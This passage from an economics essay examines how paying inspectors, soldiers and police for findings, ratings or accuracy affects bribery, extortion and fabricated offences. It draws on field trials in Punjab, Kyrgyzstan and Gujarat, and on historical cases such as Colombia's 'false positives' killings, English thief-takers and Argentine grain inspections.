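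This fits Polinsky and Shavell's finding that a reward too small to stop bribery makes bribes larger. Some owners apparently found bribery no longer worthwhile and paid their taxes instead.

The experiment in Punjab shows that a reward strengthens an inspector's bargaining position with people who owe more than they pay. It does not show that rewards led to framing. Most properties were under-taxed. Official values were on average about a fifth below those the surveyors calculated, and the reassessed properties were on average taxed at about the right amount. Evidence that rewards can lead officials to invent offences comes from other cases, such as the Colombian soldiers who killed civilians and reported them as guerrillas.

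Khan and colleagues' trial also does not rule out that some people in Punjab were over-taxed, because an average can hide errors in both directions. On their scale, official values differed from the surveyors' values by an average of 0.34 ignoring direction, but by only −0.10 when overvaluations and undervaluations cancel out. Overvaluations therefore made up about a third of the total discrepancy. Some were surely mistakes by the inspectors or the surveyors, but a few could have been threats that an inspector carried out.

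Khan and colleagues also looked for signs of excessive pressure in the records of appeals from 22 circles. The disputed amounts came to at most 1.5 per cent of annual revenue, and performance pay did not meaningfully change them. Appeals therefore did not undo the gain in revenue. The result is weaker evidence against extortion, because inspectors in Mishra and Mookherjee's model keep their demands just low enough that nobody appeals. The survey did not establish what each bribe was for, and Khan and colleagues left over-taxation out of their own model because it seemed less common.

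The second scheme, which partly tested paying for accuracy, was not very successful. Circles in the best third for taxpayer satisfaction and accurate assessments received an extra three quarters of their base salary, and circles in the worst third lost the same amount from their bonuses. Taxpayers were slightly more satisfied under this scheme than under the other two, but assessments did not become more accurate, and some evidence suggests they became less so. Revenue from the current year's taxes rose by 8.1 log points, compared with 15.2 when teams earned money only for revenue.

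The checks may have been too few to change how inspectors treated any particular owner. The surveyors visited about 25 randomly chosen properties in each circle, and a circle contains at least two thousand, so the chance that they would visit a particular misreported property was at most about one in eighty. Even if they did, one misreport would barely affect the circle's ranking.

### Paying inspectors for good ratings

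In *Bribes vs. Taxes*, Amodio, Choi and colleagues (2018) tested a bonus in the Kyrgyz Republic that depended on the opinions of the inspected firms. They focused on very small businesses, most of which could meet their tax obligations by buying a monthly or quarterly licence. A single tax officer decides which of these businesses to visit and when.

The experiment covered 50 local tax offices with 356 inspectors. Surveyors asked firms whether an inspector had visited them and, if so, to rate the encounter anonymously from 0 to 10. Some offices received a bonus for improving their average rating. Others received a similar bonus that gave more weight to smaller firms' ratings, to give inspectors less reason to target larger firms. The remaining offices received no bonus.

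Both bonuses were followed by better ratings, fewer inspections, lower costs and prices at inspected firms, and higher tax revenue. The changes in ratings, costs and prices were statistically significant only under the ordinary bonus, and the changes in inspections and revenue only under the version that favoured small firms.

Amodio and colleagues conclude that bribes fell and that firms passed on the savings to customers. They inferred this from the firms' costs and prices, whereas Khan and colleagues used reported bribes. A firm's costs could fall for other reasons, such as spending less time dealing with inspectors.

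The increase in revenue is surprising, since an inspector who wants good ratings has a reason to be lenient with tax evaders. Amodio and colleagues' explanation is that firms had been paying bribes to inspectors instead of buying licences. If inspectors make fewer visits in search of bribes, more firms may pay the tax.

Under the ordinary bonus, inspectors also shifted their visits toward firms whose customers were less sensitive to prices. Such firms can recover more of a bribe by raising their prices, so they presumably resent it less and give the inspector a better rating. Inspectors showed no such preference when small firms' ratings counted for more.

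A rating gives an innocent owner a way to hurt an inspector who threatens her, and because it is anonymous, he can't easily take revenge. But a single rating has little effect on the bonus, which depended on the average for all the firms visited by an office's inspectors, of whom there were about seven. This probably weakens the protection, though it also makes it harder for a guilty owner to threaten an honest inspector with a bad rating.

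### Paying auditors for accuracy in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited each year by private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves, so an auditor who reported the truth risked losing a customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher.

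The two-year trial covered 473 factories. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random selection of factories to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report. According to Khan and colleagues, better incentives also led some officials in Punjab to report more honestly, but incentives can increase bribes wherever collusion continues.

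The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the same auditors were subject to all of them. Mookherjee and Tsumagari attribute its success to random assignment, but the backchecks or the central fund may have mattered just as much. Auditors were paid for accuracy only in the second year, and always alongside the other reforms.

Like the Punjab trial, this one dealt mainly with reports that were too favourable. Few auditors had any reason to exaggerate a factory's pollution, since the factory was their customer. The trial is therefore a good test of whether accuracy pay can be part of a system that stops inspectors from overlooking violations, but a much weaker test of whether it stops them from inventing violations.

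### Findings, satisfaction or accuracy

The three kinds of payment give an inspector different reasons to lie. Suppose a city offers its restaurant inspector $3,000 for each violation he reports, for each good rating from an owner, or for each accurate report. When the city pays for accuracy, an honest colleague checks one report in five, and the inspector loses the $3,000 if the colleague finds an error. The table shows how much the inspector gains or loses, on average, by lying.

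| The inspector earns $3,000 for | Reporting a violation in a clean kitchen | Passing a dirty kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| A reported violation | Gains $3,000 | Loses $3,000 |
| A good rating | Loses $3,000 | Gains $3,000 |
| An accurate report | Loses $600 | Loses $600 |

Only paying inspectors for accuracy discourages them both from passing a dirty kitchen and from reporting false violations in a clean one. An inspector paid this way would lose money by carrying out a threat against a clean kitchen, so the threat is not credible unless the inspector is willing to accept that loss to keep up a frightening reputation. Even a small payment has this effect, because the inspector gains nothing from the false report itself.

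Bribery is harder to stop. The owner of the dirty kitchen faces a $10,000 fine, and if the colleague checks one report in five, a false pass saves her $8,000 on average. She can easily compensate the inspector, who expects to lose $600. Unless there are other penalties for bribery, the payment for an accurate report would have to be $40,000 to prevent the deal. This may be why accuracy pay looks more promising in Gujarat, where it was added to random assignment and central payment, than in Punjab, where the same inspectors kept dealing with the same owners.

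Payment for satisfaction is most likely to help where inspectors spend their time collecting bribes, as the Kyrgyz officers apparently did, because little is lost if they make fewer visits. It would be a bad way to pay inspectors who look for contaminated food. Payment for findings raised the most money in Punjab, where most properties were under-taxed, so inspectors could earn more by reporting real violations. If most owners had already been paying what they owed, inspectors could have increased their commissions only by overcharging.

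An auditor's pay for accuracy also depends on what the second inspector can see. If a factory releases most of its smoke at night and the second inspector visits at noon, an auditor who reported the smoke truthfully will appear to have exaggerated and will lose his bonus. He may then learn to leave out violations that the second inspector would probably miss.

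## Statistical studies of official records

Researchers cannot ethically run a trial of the most harmful rewards, so they have to rely on records left by officials and outside observers to find out whether such rewards led officials to invent offences.

Suppose a city starts paying its restaurant inspectors for each violation they report, and reported violations rise by half. The inspectors may be looking harder or inventing violations. Researchers can't tell which from the total alone, but it helps if someone outside the health department has determined which reports were false. If inspectors are only looking harder, true reports should rise, and false ones should rise no faster than the extra work would explain. A sharp rise in false reports with no rise in true ones suggests fabrication.

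Researchers can also compare districts. An inspector who falsely reports mouse droppings is least likely to be caught where nobody checks his work, so false reports should increase most in those districts. They should also fall when the payments stop. But districts with weak checks usually differ from others in many ways, and a city may change other policies when it changes the payments.

### Rewards for dead guerrillas in Colombia

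In Colombia, "false positives" are civilians whom soldiers killed and then presented as guerrillas killed in combat. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) studied whether rewards for killing guerrillas led to more of these murders.

The army began rewarding combat deaths with money, leave, medals and promotions soon after Álvaro Uribe became president in August 2002. A secret army directive of November 2005 listed payments for killing or capturing members of armed groups. The payments were in principle for outside informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some soldiers collected them. The directive allowed at most 15 rewards for top leaders but set no limit for ordinary fighters. A unit did not need a superior's approval before an operation, and it could justify a killing with intelligence produced afterwards.

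Soldiers lured civilians to remote places, killed them and put weapons on their bodies. They typically chose petty criminals, homeless people and people with mental illnesses. Some of the staging was careless. One victim had his boots on the wrong feet, and forensic tests showed that a gun placed in a victim's hand had not been fired. The government ended the rewards after 2008, when the press reported that soldiers had abducted and murdered 22 men from Soacha, a town near Bogotá.

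The soldiers framed their victims to collect the reward for the report and did not extort them. Most of the victims were too poor to offer anything worth more than the reward.

Acemoglu and colleagues compared brigades led by colonels with brigades led by generals. The army grew so fast under Uribe that it ran out of generals to command its brigades and appointed colonels instead. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, so a colonel had more to gain from a high body count than a general did.

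### A model of true and false positives

In the model, an officer can put effort into fighting guerrillas and into murdering civilians to pass them off as guerrillas. Fighting also kills some civilians by accident. The officer's superiors reward him for killing people they believe were guerrillas, and he can deceive them more easily where local courts are weak.

Let *r* be the size of the reward, *v* how much the officer cares about it, and *a* the extent to which civilian deaths pass as guerrilla deaths. Let *u* measure how many civilians die by accident in real fighting, and let *c* and *d* measure how costly murder and fighting are to the officer. In the simplest case, where neither activity makes the other harder, he chooses

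effort on murder = *vra*/*c*

effort on fighting = *vr*(1 + *au*)/*d*.

A larger reward increases both, and the increase is greater for an officer who badly wants to be promoted. No level of reward is safe here, unlike in Polinsky and Shavell's model, because the first small effort at murder has almost no downside for the officer.

Weak courts increase the effort an officer puts into murder more than the effort he puts into fighting. Suppose *a* is 0.5 in a town with good courts and 0.9 in a town with bad ones. The officer then puts 80 per cent more effort into murder in the second town. If *u* is 0.1, he also puts about 4 per cent more effort into fighting, because he gets credit for more of the civilians he kills by accident. If murder takes time away from fighting, he may even fight less where courts are weak.

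This gives a way to tell murder from accident. If all the civilian deaths were accidents, the rewards should have increased both civilian and guerrilla deaths more in places with weak courts. If soldiers were murdering civilians, the rewards should have increased civilian deaths more in those places, but not necessarily guerrilla deaths.

### What happened to the two counts

To test this, Acemoglu and colleagues needed figures that did not come from the army. The official figures were not believable, because they implied that more than 50,000 guerrillas had died, surrendered or been captured between 2002 and 2007, when estimates put the guerrillas' strength at about 15,000. The researchers instead used data from CINEP, a Jesuit research organisation that collects reports of violence from newspapers and local groups, especially the clergy.

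The table shows the average number of deaths a year per 1,000 municipalities. The rebels include some paramilitaries, and the last row is calculated from the other two.

| | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 (rewards) | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians presented as rebels | 22 | 207 | 8 |
| Rebels killed | 1,267 | 868 | 185 |
| Civilians per 100 rebels | 2 | 24 | 4 |

Murders of civilians rose more than ninefold while rebel deaths fell by almost a third. Accidents in a more intense war would not produce this pattern. But other things changed besides the rewards. A peace process had collapsed shortly before, and the guerrillas later retreated to more remote areas, which probably reduced the number of rebels killed.

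The main analysis therefore compares 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010 to test whether the rewards were followed by a larger increase in murders where colonels commanded more of the brigades and where courts were weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues measured court weakness by the share of all complaints against public officials in 1995–1999 that concerned judicial staff. Because the measure is a share, a town does not appear to have good courts simply because people there rarely complain about anything.

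Murders increased significantly more both where colonels were in command and where courts were weak. Rebel deaths did not increase more where courts were weak, which is evidence against the explanation that the killings were accidents. The study also estimates what would have happened under the same rewards if no colonels had been in command, or if courts everywhere had been as good as the best.

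| | Civilians murdered | Rebels killed |
|---|---|---|
| Generals command every brigade | About 6% fewer | About 2% fewer |
| Every municipality has the best courts | About 9.5% fewer | About 1–2% more |

Better courts would apparently have saved lives without helping the guerrillas, but the effects are small next to the ninefold increase. Most of the increase was nationwide, in places with good and bad courts alike, so comparing municipalities cannot explain it. The evidence that the rewards caused most of the increase comes from its timing and from what soldiers and officers later admitted.

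The authors warn that the estimates "do not correspond to causal effects" and that they cannot rule out other changes over the same period. Places with more colonels or weaker courts showed no unusual increase in 2002, just before the rewards began, which is reassuring. The differences also disappeared after 2008, although the average share of brigades under colonels roughly doubled, from 22 to 44 per cent. If colonels were simply worse at controlling their troops, the murders should have continued.

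The finding about courts is more robust than the one about colonels. When the researchers allowed each municipality its own trend, the estimates for courts barely changed, but those for colonels shrank by 30 to 50 per cent and were statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The estimates for colonels were also not significant without the controls for differences between municipalities.

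One brigade's history supports the finding about colonels. A colonel who confessed to 57 of these murders said that his commander, also a colonel, had wanted the brigade to rank first in rebels killed. The commander set targets and advised his subordinates on how to claim rewards. After a general took over and investigated, reported killings fell from 181 to 60 a year.

In places with more colonels, complaints against judicial staff also became a larger share of all complaints during the reward period. A possible explanation, based on the model, is that officers who profit from false reports benefit when courts cannot investigate them. Security did not discernibly improve in these places.

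### The tribunal's count

Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a tribunal, has since investigated many of the deaths individually. On the Caribbean coast, JEP (2025) examined a representative sample of 796 deaths that 19 military units had reported as combat deaths between 2002 and 2008. It concluded that 604 of them, about 76 per cent, were unlawful. Such an audit is more convincing than a comparison of trends because it starts from the army's own reports and establishes what happened in each case.

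The tribunal's count of victims has risen twice in 2026. In April it rose from 6,402 to 7,837, but Dorado Suaza (2026), in *Colombia's JEP increases number of 'false positive' killings to 7,837*, explains that the tribunal also extended the period covered, from 2002–2008 to 1990–2016. In November the tribunal added 124 victims, bringing the total to 7,961, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026).

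These are named victims compiled from many databases and testimonies. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026) reports that the tribunal has established the time, place and manner of death for a smaller number, 2,702 people killed between 2002 and 2008, with a peak of 856 in 2007. Of these, 2,077 died in 2005–2008, or about 520 a year, compared with about 210 a year in 2002–2004. This is consistent with rewards having an effect that grew over time, though the figures also depend on which cases the tribunal chose to investigate.

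The tribunal attributes the killings to several causes besides rewards. It says they began with hostility towards supposed guerrilla sympathisers, collusion with paramilitaries and pressure for results, then spread nationwide from 2005 to 2008 under an unwritten policy of measuring success mainly by the number of combat deaths. The tribunal named ten retired generals as bearing the greatest responsibility. Three of them, including the former army commander Mario Montoya, have said they will not accept responsibility, and their cases have gone to the tribunal's investigation and prosecution unit.

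The accusations against generals are consistent with the finding about colonels. The accused generals held posts above the brigades, where they could decide what counted as success, and the colonels below them competed to achieve it.

The study's data missed many of the victims in the new counts. CINEP recorded 1,181 victims in the study's municipalities between 2000 and 2010, fewer than one in five of the 6,402 that the tribunal counted for 2002–2008 alone. Some of the missing victims may be in the data as rebels killed in combat. If so, real rebel deaths fell even further than the table shows, and the contrast between the two counts would be sharper. The comparison between municipalities is less certain because it depends on priests and reporters having missed a similar share of murders everywhere.

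### Tickets without drivers in Connecticut

Fabrication can also show up when two sets of records should agree but don't. Connecticut state police report their traffic stops to a database meant to detect racial profiling, and the state courts separately record every ticket. In 2023, analysts at the University of Connecticut compared the two sources for more than 800,000 tickets issued over seven years.

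*Audit Finds Connecticut State Police Falsified Traffic Stop Data* (Insurance Journal, 2023) reports that analysts had "a high level of confidence" that Connecticut state troopers had falsified at least 25,966 records, about 3 per cent of the tickets. Under broader criteria, the number could be as high as 58,553, or about 7 per cent. Ken Barone, one of the analysts, explained that a ticket a trooper really issued should have a matching court record.

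There was good reason to suspect fraud, because journalists had already revealed that four troopers created fake tickets for personal gain (Wilton Bulletin, 2023). Two of them were suspended, one for ten days and the other for two, and the other two retired before their superiors could discipline them, according to Yale Daily News' *State police under investigation for falsified ticket scandal*.

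Rolling Stone's *A Trooper Issued More than 1,000 Fake Tickets* (2023) reports that the fake tickets did not lead to fines or court dates for any driver. A trooper who only wants credit for being busy doesn't need to frame anyone, and inventing both the driver and the offence is safer because an imaginary driver can't complain. The false records distorted the database, making it look as if troopers stopped more white drivers and fewer minority drivers than they really did.

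But a missing court record does not prove that a trooper lied, because he may have entered the wrong ticket number or recorded a warning as a ticket. Governor Ned Lamont ordered an independent investigation, which reported in February 2024. The investigators blamed poor data entry and training rather than intentional falsification, according to Connecticut Public (2024). They also found that the police had failed to respond effectively when they learned of falsified records in 2018.

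The civil liberties group ACLU-CT, in *New Report on False State Police Ticket Records Raises Questions and Concerns* (2024), said that a careful reading of the new report had only reinforced its concerns. The auditors' figure is best treated as a count of records that need explaining. If the investigators were right, it overstates the number of deliberate fakes, but nobody has established by how much.

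The pattern of mismatches could help distinguish mistakes from fabrication. A trooper who misunderstands a form will probably make the same mistake all year, whereas one who invents tickets to impress his superiors has more reason to do it just before they review his work. Mistakes should also be about as common among troopers who gain nothing from extra tickets as among those who benefit. In Colombia the rewards began and ended within the period of the data, which allowed this sort of comparison. The Connecticut audit compared records but not rewards, so it could reveal false entries but not their cause.

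### Police who keep what they collect

American police departments and local governments often keep money from fines or from property that officers seize. Several economists have found that this affects what the police do. Baicker and Jacobson (*Finders Keepers*, 2007) studied laws that let police keep assets seized in drug cases. They found that local governments took back much of the gain by cutting police budgets, and that police responded to the incentive that remained.

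Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok (2019), in *To Serve and Collect*, found that where officials could more easily keep seized property, larger local government deficits were associated with more arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drug offences and drunk driving. Arrests of white people for the same offences did not follow this pattern.

These results show that money influences whom the police arrest, but they do not show that officers invented offences. Many people who carry drugs are never caught, so a department can make more genuine arrests by searching more people. It can also search one group more than another, which is unfair even if every arrest is for a real offence. To detect invented offences, a researcher would need to know whether the additional cases were weaker, for example whether courts dismissed more of them or laboratories more often found that the seized substance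 was not a drug.

Makowsky and Stratmann (2011), in *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents*, compared traffic tickets with an outside measure, the number of accidents and injuries. They found that Massachusetts towns issued more tickets when their budgets fell short, and that the additional tickets reduced both accidents and injuries. If officers had been ticketing careful drivers at random, dangerous drivers would have had little reason to slow down. The fall in accidents therefore suggests that many of the additional tickets were for real violations, though some may have been false, since drivers may also slow down wherever they see more police.

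The difference from Colombia may be partly due to how easily officials could find more real cases. Speeding is common, so an officer who wants to write more tickets can find real speeders by standing at the roadside. Guerrillas hid and shot back, so a soldier under pressure for results had a much stronger reason to look for an easier victim.

### Extortion that leaves no report

All these methods work only if someone has filed a false report. They cannot detect successful extortion, because the inspector takes the money and files a true report.

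A crackdown on extortion can therefore make the records look worse. If it leads inspectors to frame people instead, as Polinsky and Shavell warn, a researcher comparing the records before and after would see false reports rise from zero. He might conclude that inspectors had become corrupt, although just as many innocent people had been losing money to extortion before the crackdown.

A low number of false reports can mean that inspectors are honest or that their victims always pay to avoid them. The Colombian records show as much as they do because soldiers had to produce a body to get their reward. When an inspector can take money instead of filing a false report, researchers need evidence from outside the official records, such as the survey in Punjab that asked property owners what people like them usually paid.

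## Documented cases of extortion and false findings

When extortion succeeds, the inspector files a true report that gives no sign of it, so most evidence comes from people who had a reason to talk and the means to be heard. A constable may catch an accomplice, for example, or shipowners may fear prosecution for the payments they have been making. Victims without such help rarely appear in any record, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common the practice is. The strength of the evidence also varies. English courts convicted thief-takers of conspiracy and murder, whereas critics of American crime laboratories have identified an incentive for bias but have not measured its effect.

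### Thief-takers in England

In 1692 Parliament began offering £40 to anyone who caught a highway robber and successfully prosecuted him, along with the robber's horse, weapons and goods. Later laws offered the same sum for burglars and coiners, among others (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022, *Blood money and the bloody code*). Between 1720 and 1752, royal proclamations usually added another £100 for robberies in and around London. An artisan family at the time spent about £40 a year. Some men, known as thief-takers, made a business of collecting these rewards.

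In July 1754 four thief-takers, Stephen McDaniel, John Berry, James Egan and James Salmon, arranged a robbery at Deptford, just outside London. They got two young men, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, to rob Salmon on the highway, and then prosecuted them for it. Each conviction would earn £40 under the statute, and the people of Deptford had offered a further reward. The statutory money alone would have given each of the four men £20, or half a year's spending for an artisan family.

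Joseph Cox, the high constable of the district, found out in time. His *A faithful narrative of the most wicked and inhuman transactions* describes how he seized the gang's agent, a man named Blee, and hid him so well that the others could not learn what had become of him. Cox then let the prosecution go ahead and waited at Maidstone until the court had convicted Kelly and Ellis of a capital crime before arresting their accusers. Waiting presumably gave him a stronger case, because by then the gang had sworn to its story in court.

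In February 1756 the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, convicted all four men of conspiracy. According to a newspaper report reprinted in *Thief-taking and thief-making in Deptford* (carolineld, 2009), each had to stand in the pillory twice and give security for three years' good behaviour. Kelly and Ellis had by then escaped hanging.

The authorities hanged Joshua Kidden in February 1754 for robbing a woman named Mary Jones, although he insisted he was innocent and the prison chaplain believed him. According to London Lives, a history of the city's poor, a court convicted the thief-takers McDaniel, Berry and Jones of his murder in June 1756, but the authorities never carried out their death sentences. Lawyers may have doubted that murder by perjury was a valid offence, or officials may have feared what the thief-takers could reveal about them.

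The evidence against Kidden was testimony, one of the weakest kinds of evidence. A false victim and one or two confident witnesses could produce a conviction, and courts then were inclined to believe thief-takers. The gang probably had little to gain by asking its victims for money first, because the reward was likely worth more than they could pay, as with the civilians whom Colombian soldiers murdered. Thief-takers did threaten working thieves, who had something to offer. Jonathan Wild, the most famous thief-taker, controlled thieves this way until his execution in 1725.

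Historians disagree about how typical the McDaniel gang was. Ruth Paley thinks such corruption was endemic. Clayton and Shoemaker find little evidence of it beyond a few scandals, and show that most people who received rewards did not make a living from them. They identified 485 people who shared in London rewards between 1728 and 1733, and 91.5 per cent of them appeared in only one of the 28 court sessions with surviving records. Most of those whose role is known were victims of the crime or witnesses to it.

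Their figures for the gang's time are less reassuring. Between 1749 and 1751, thief-takers and the Bow Street Runners, a new force of semi-official detectives, made up almost a fifth of the recipients but shared in almost half of the London rewards. McDaniel's gang also seems to have avoided the Old Bailey by prosecuting its victims outside London, so the London records would omit much of what it did.

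The most extreme figure is in the title of a later pamphlet, *Hone's interesting history of the memorable blood conspiracy*, which accuses the gang of taking seventy lives by false testimony for £1,720. Seventy rewards of £40 would have come to £2,800. The pamphlet can be right about both the seventy lives and the £1,720 only if other people received much of the reward money, which is possible, since judges divided a typical reward among seven people. But the courts established far fewer than seventy victims.

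The rewards also affected cases of real theft. Clayton and Shoemaker found that over two thirds more people stood trial for highway robbery at the Old Bailey when the £100 reward was available. Part of that increase may have been genuine, because the government offered the reward when robbery seemed to be getting worse. But witnesses also had a reason to exaggerate, since they earned nothing for a theft unless the jury found it was a robbery or burglary. In 1786 a judge complained that an officer had "strained the evidence" by swearing that the prisoner had tried to escape, which other witnesses denied.

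Cox stopped the gang, but the government kept paying rewards. It had dropped the £100 payments in 1752, partly because of worries about perjury, but it kept the £40 payments until 1818. In the early 1780s it made more than twice as many of these each year as it had around 1750. While the rewards lasted, the main protection for innocent people was the courts' suspicion of accusers. Between 1730 and 1732 a man named John Waller accused one innocent person after another of robbery, but juries acquitted several of them, and judges who distrusted him saved all but one of those convicted. By the 1780s, defence lawyers were asking prosecution witnesses what price they expected for the prisoner's blood.

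### Grain ships in Argentina

Before loading grain in Argentina, a ship has to pass an inspection of its holds by Senasa, the national food safety agency. A rejected ship goes off hire and waits in port, where each extra day could cost more than $50,000, according to *Argentina Maritime Anti-Corruption Network (MACN)*, published by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. The Basel Institute on Governance (2017) reports that the inspection officially cost about $100, and that inspectors largely decided for themselves how many insects or how much dirt was too much. Over the years, and especially during the commodities boom, demands for payment grew from a few dollars to an average of several thousand dollars per ship.

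This threat could work without any direct reward for rejecting ships. An inspector who failed a clean hold risked little, because nobody could easily prove that the hold had been clean enough. If he dealt with the same port agents repeatedly, failing a clean hold also helped him maintain a frightening reputation, as in Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model.

A captain who expected to lose a full day would have been better off paying even $40,000. The much lower demands suggest that refusing did not always delay the ship by a day, or that inspectors preferred sums too small to be worth contesting.

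The case came to light through the Maritime Anti-Corruption Network, a group of shipping companies that collects anonymous reports of corrupt demands. Its members had reasons to report beyond the money they were losing, because laws against bribing foreign officials had made paying riskier. In 2014 the network noticed frequent reports of large cash demands in Argentina. The Basel Institute on Governance gives an estimate of about $30 million a year for illegal demands there, but this appears to cover customs declarations and other onboard checks as well as hold inspections.

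The network and a local partner then interviewed more than 40 people, including shipowners, port agents, private surveyors and the public inspectors. BSR's *The Maritime Anti-Corruption Network* reports that these interviews pointed to a mid-level network of officials and private individuals who were responding to incentives for corruption. Some of the people who helped ships through port may therefore have profited from the corruption.

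In November 2017 the network announced a new regulation for these inspections. Senasa put its records on a computer system and introduced cross-checks, which made it harder for a single official to decide the outcome of an inspection. By January 2019 reported incidents had fallen by more than 90 per cent, according to The Maritime Executive's *Reported Corruption Incidents Down Ninety Percent in Argentina* (2019).

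That figure comes from the network's own anonymous reports and is given as a percentage without the underlying counts. Reports can fall because there are fewer demands, because fewer captains report them, or because fewer ships call. Aduana News' *Ports* describes the improvement as a 90 per cent reduction in unjustified delays, which is a different measure.

There is some independent support for the improvement. In its March 2017 notice *Argentina*, BIMCO, another shipping association, said that it too was receiving fewer complaints about unfair inspections. The new regulation was announced eight months later, so it cannot explain all of the decline. BIMCO credited the attention that the government and Senasa were paying to the problem. If that attention was the main cause, the improvement could fade when they turn to other matters. The network's vice chairman told TradeWinds that there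 was more to do in Argentina, despite progress at the port of Rosario.

None of these sources establishes how many of the payments were extortion in the economists' sense. UNODC describes illicit demands "including cases of extortion", so some of the demands may have been of other kinds. A captain with rotting grain in the corners of his hold may have been glad to pay and would have had no reason to mention the grain in an anonymous report.

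Large demands like those in Argentina also seem to be unusual. The network has now collected nearly 65,000 reports from more than 1,300 ports, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *How targeting maritime corruption can save and generate millions annually*. Fields reports in *Industry needs to work together to tackle illicit demands for goods* that 61 per cent of the demands were for cigarettes when the network had a little over 50,000 reports. But 71 per cent of demands caused or threatened a delay, so even an official who wants only a few cartons of cigarettes relies mainly on the cost of delay to get them.

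### Profit-driven enforcement in China

In China, police and other agencies have travelled to distant provinces to investigate private companies, freeze their accounts and seize their property, a practice known as "deep-sea fishing" or "distant-water fishing". Caixin Global's *China's law enforcement overhaul takes aim at private sector shakedowns* (2025) says that the financial interests of local authorities often motivated these actions.

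Fu Fangjian, a finance professor quoted by Singapore Management University, said that some local agencies had frequently imposed unjust penalties on private companies because their governments were short of money. The penalties went to a government body rather than to an individual inspector. Fu thought the problem had eased after the central government issued special bonds to relieve local budgets.

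An agency that freezes a company's money can extract a fine without forging evidence. Suppose officials from another province freeze 10 million yuan belonging to a manufacturer that has to pay its workers on Friday. Even if the company has done nothing wrong and would win its case in six months, it may agree to a fine of 1 million yuan to get the rest back in time. The official file then records a violation and an accepted penalty. The agency may never have knowingly filed a false report, because it did not have to find out whether the company was guilty.

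Business owners could do little to stop this on their own, since the agencies that took their money also had the power to investigate them. The practice drew national attention when the central government came to see it as a threat to a slowing economy. Premier Li Qiang led a study session on administrative enforcement in December 2024, according to Caixin Global's *How to tackle profit-driven law enforcement through institutional reforms* (2024). In March 2025 the authorities began a nationwide campaign, and a law on the private economy that took effect that May forbids officials to enforce the law across regional borders for profit. Provinces in east China followed with joint rules, which Caixin Global's *East China provinces team up to curb profit-driven policing of businesses* (2025) describes as the first coordinated regional effort of its kind.

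Prosecutors handled more than 19,000 cases of improper cross-regional or profit-driven enforcement between March and the end of 2025, according to their figures in *Judicial oversight campaign tackles improper enforcement against businesses* (Yang, 2026). By June 2026, the authorities had dealt with more than 66,000 tip-offs and helped companies recover 30.7 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Ministry of Justice figures in *China curbs excessive policing of enterprises* (Yang, 2026). That averages about 465,000 yuan ($68,000) per tip-off.

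These numbers amount to an official admission that the practice was widespread, but they do not show how many companies were innocent. The campaign covers excessive inspections, arbitrary fees and improper seizures as well as profit-driven cases, and an agency can improperly seize property from a company that did break the law. The figures also come from the bodies running the campaign, which have reason to report success, and the ministry's figures appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper.

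The ministry reported that administrative inspections fell by 34 per cent from the year before, while the share that identified a problem rose by nearly 19 percentage points. Officials said this showed the value of precision over frequency, but the change is especially hard to interpret. The total number of problems found could have risen if inspectors had previously found a problem in fewer than about 37 per cent of their visits.

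Better targeting would produce that result, but so would inspectors who feel they must justify each visit they are still allowed to make and write something down every time. To tell the two apart, the ministry could have someone else inspect a random sample of the same companies, or publish how many findings companies overturned on appeal.

The campaign is still going on. In March 2026, *SPP outlines plans to deepen supervision of illegal cross-jurisdictional and profit-driven law* (2026) set out the Supreme People's Procuratorate's further work for the year, and the government's plan for 2026–2030 includes a permanent system for regulating how officials enforce the law against companies. A permanent system matters because a campaign mostly changes what officials expect to be punished for while it lasts, and local governments that keep what they collect will have the same motive when it ends.

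### Hannover Re and Moody's

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to pay its debts, and the company usually pays for the rating. An agency can also publish an unsolicited rating, which the company did not request or pay for. A bad rating can frighten investors and customers, so an agency could in principle use one to make a company buy its services.

Hannover Re, a German company that insures other insurers, said that Moody's had pressured it to pay for ratings, in an account The Washington Post published in 2004. Hannover Re was already paying two other agencies in 1998, when Moody's began rating it without being asked. Moody's wrote that it looked forward to a time when the company would pay. Hannover Re kept refusing, and Moody's gave it lower ratings over the following years. The fee at stake was modest for a large insurer. Moody's said it charged corporate borrowers $50,000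 to $300,000 for a rating, according to Post reporting carried in NBC News' *Credit raters draw criticism*.

Moody's defended its rating on financial grounds. In March 2003 it cut Hannover Re two steps, from A2 to Baa1, after an earlier two-step cut from Aa3. It pointed to the large sums that Hannover Re expected to collect from other reinsurers, who might not pay. Hannover Re replied in a statement, *Moody's Insurance Financial Strength Rating for Hannover Re* (GlobeNewswire, 2003), that 89 per cent of this money was due from companies that Standard & Poor's rated A or higher. Agencies also defend unsolicited ratings in general, arguing that a weak company should not be able to escape a bad rating by declining to buy one.

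Hannover Re also complained that Moody's had used only public information. PropertyCasualty360's *Reinsurance Firms Ratings Drift Lower* (2003) reports that Standard & Poor's and A.M. Best, which had access to more information, rated the company AA and A+ on their own scales. The Moody's grade is equivalent to BBB+ at Standard & Poor's, five steps below AA. An analyst at Commerzbank Securities also thought Moody's was missing some of the security in the company's balance sheet.

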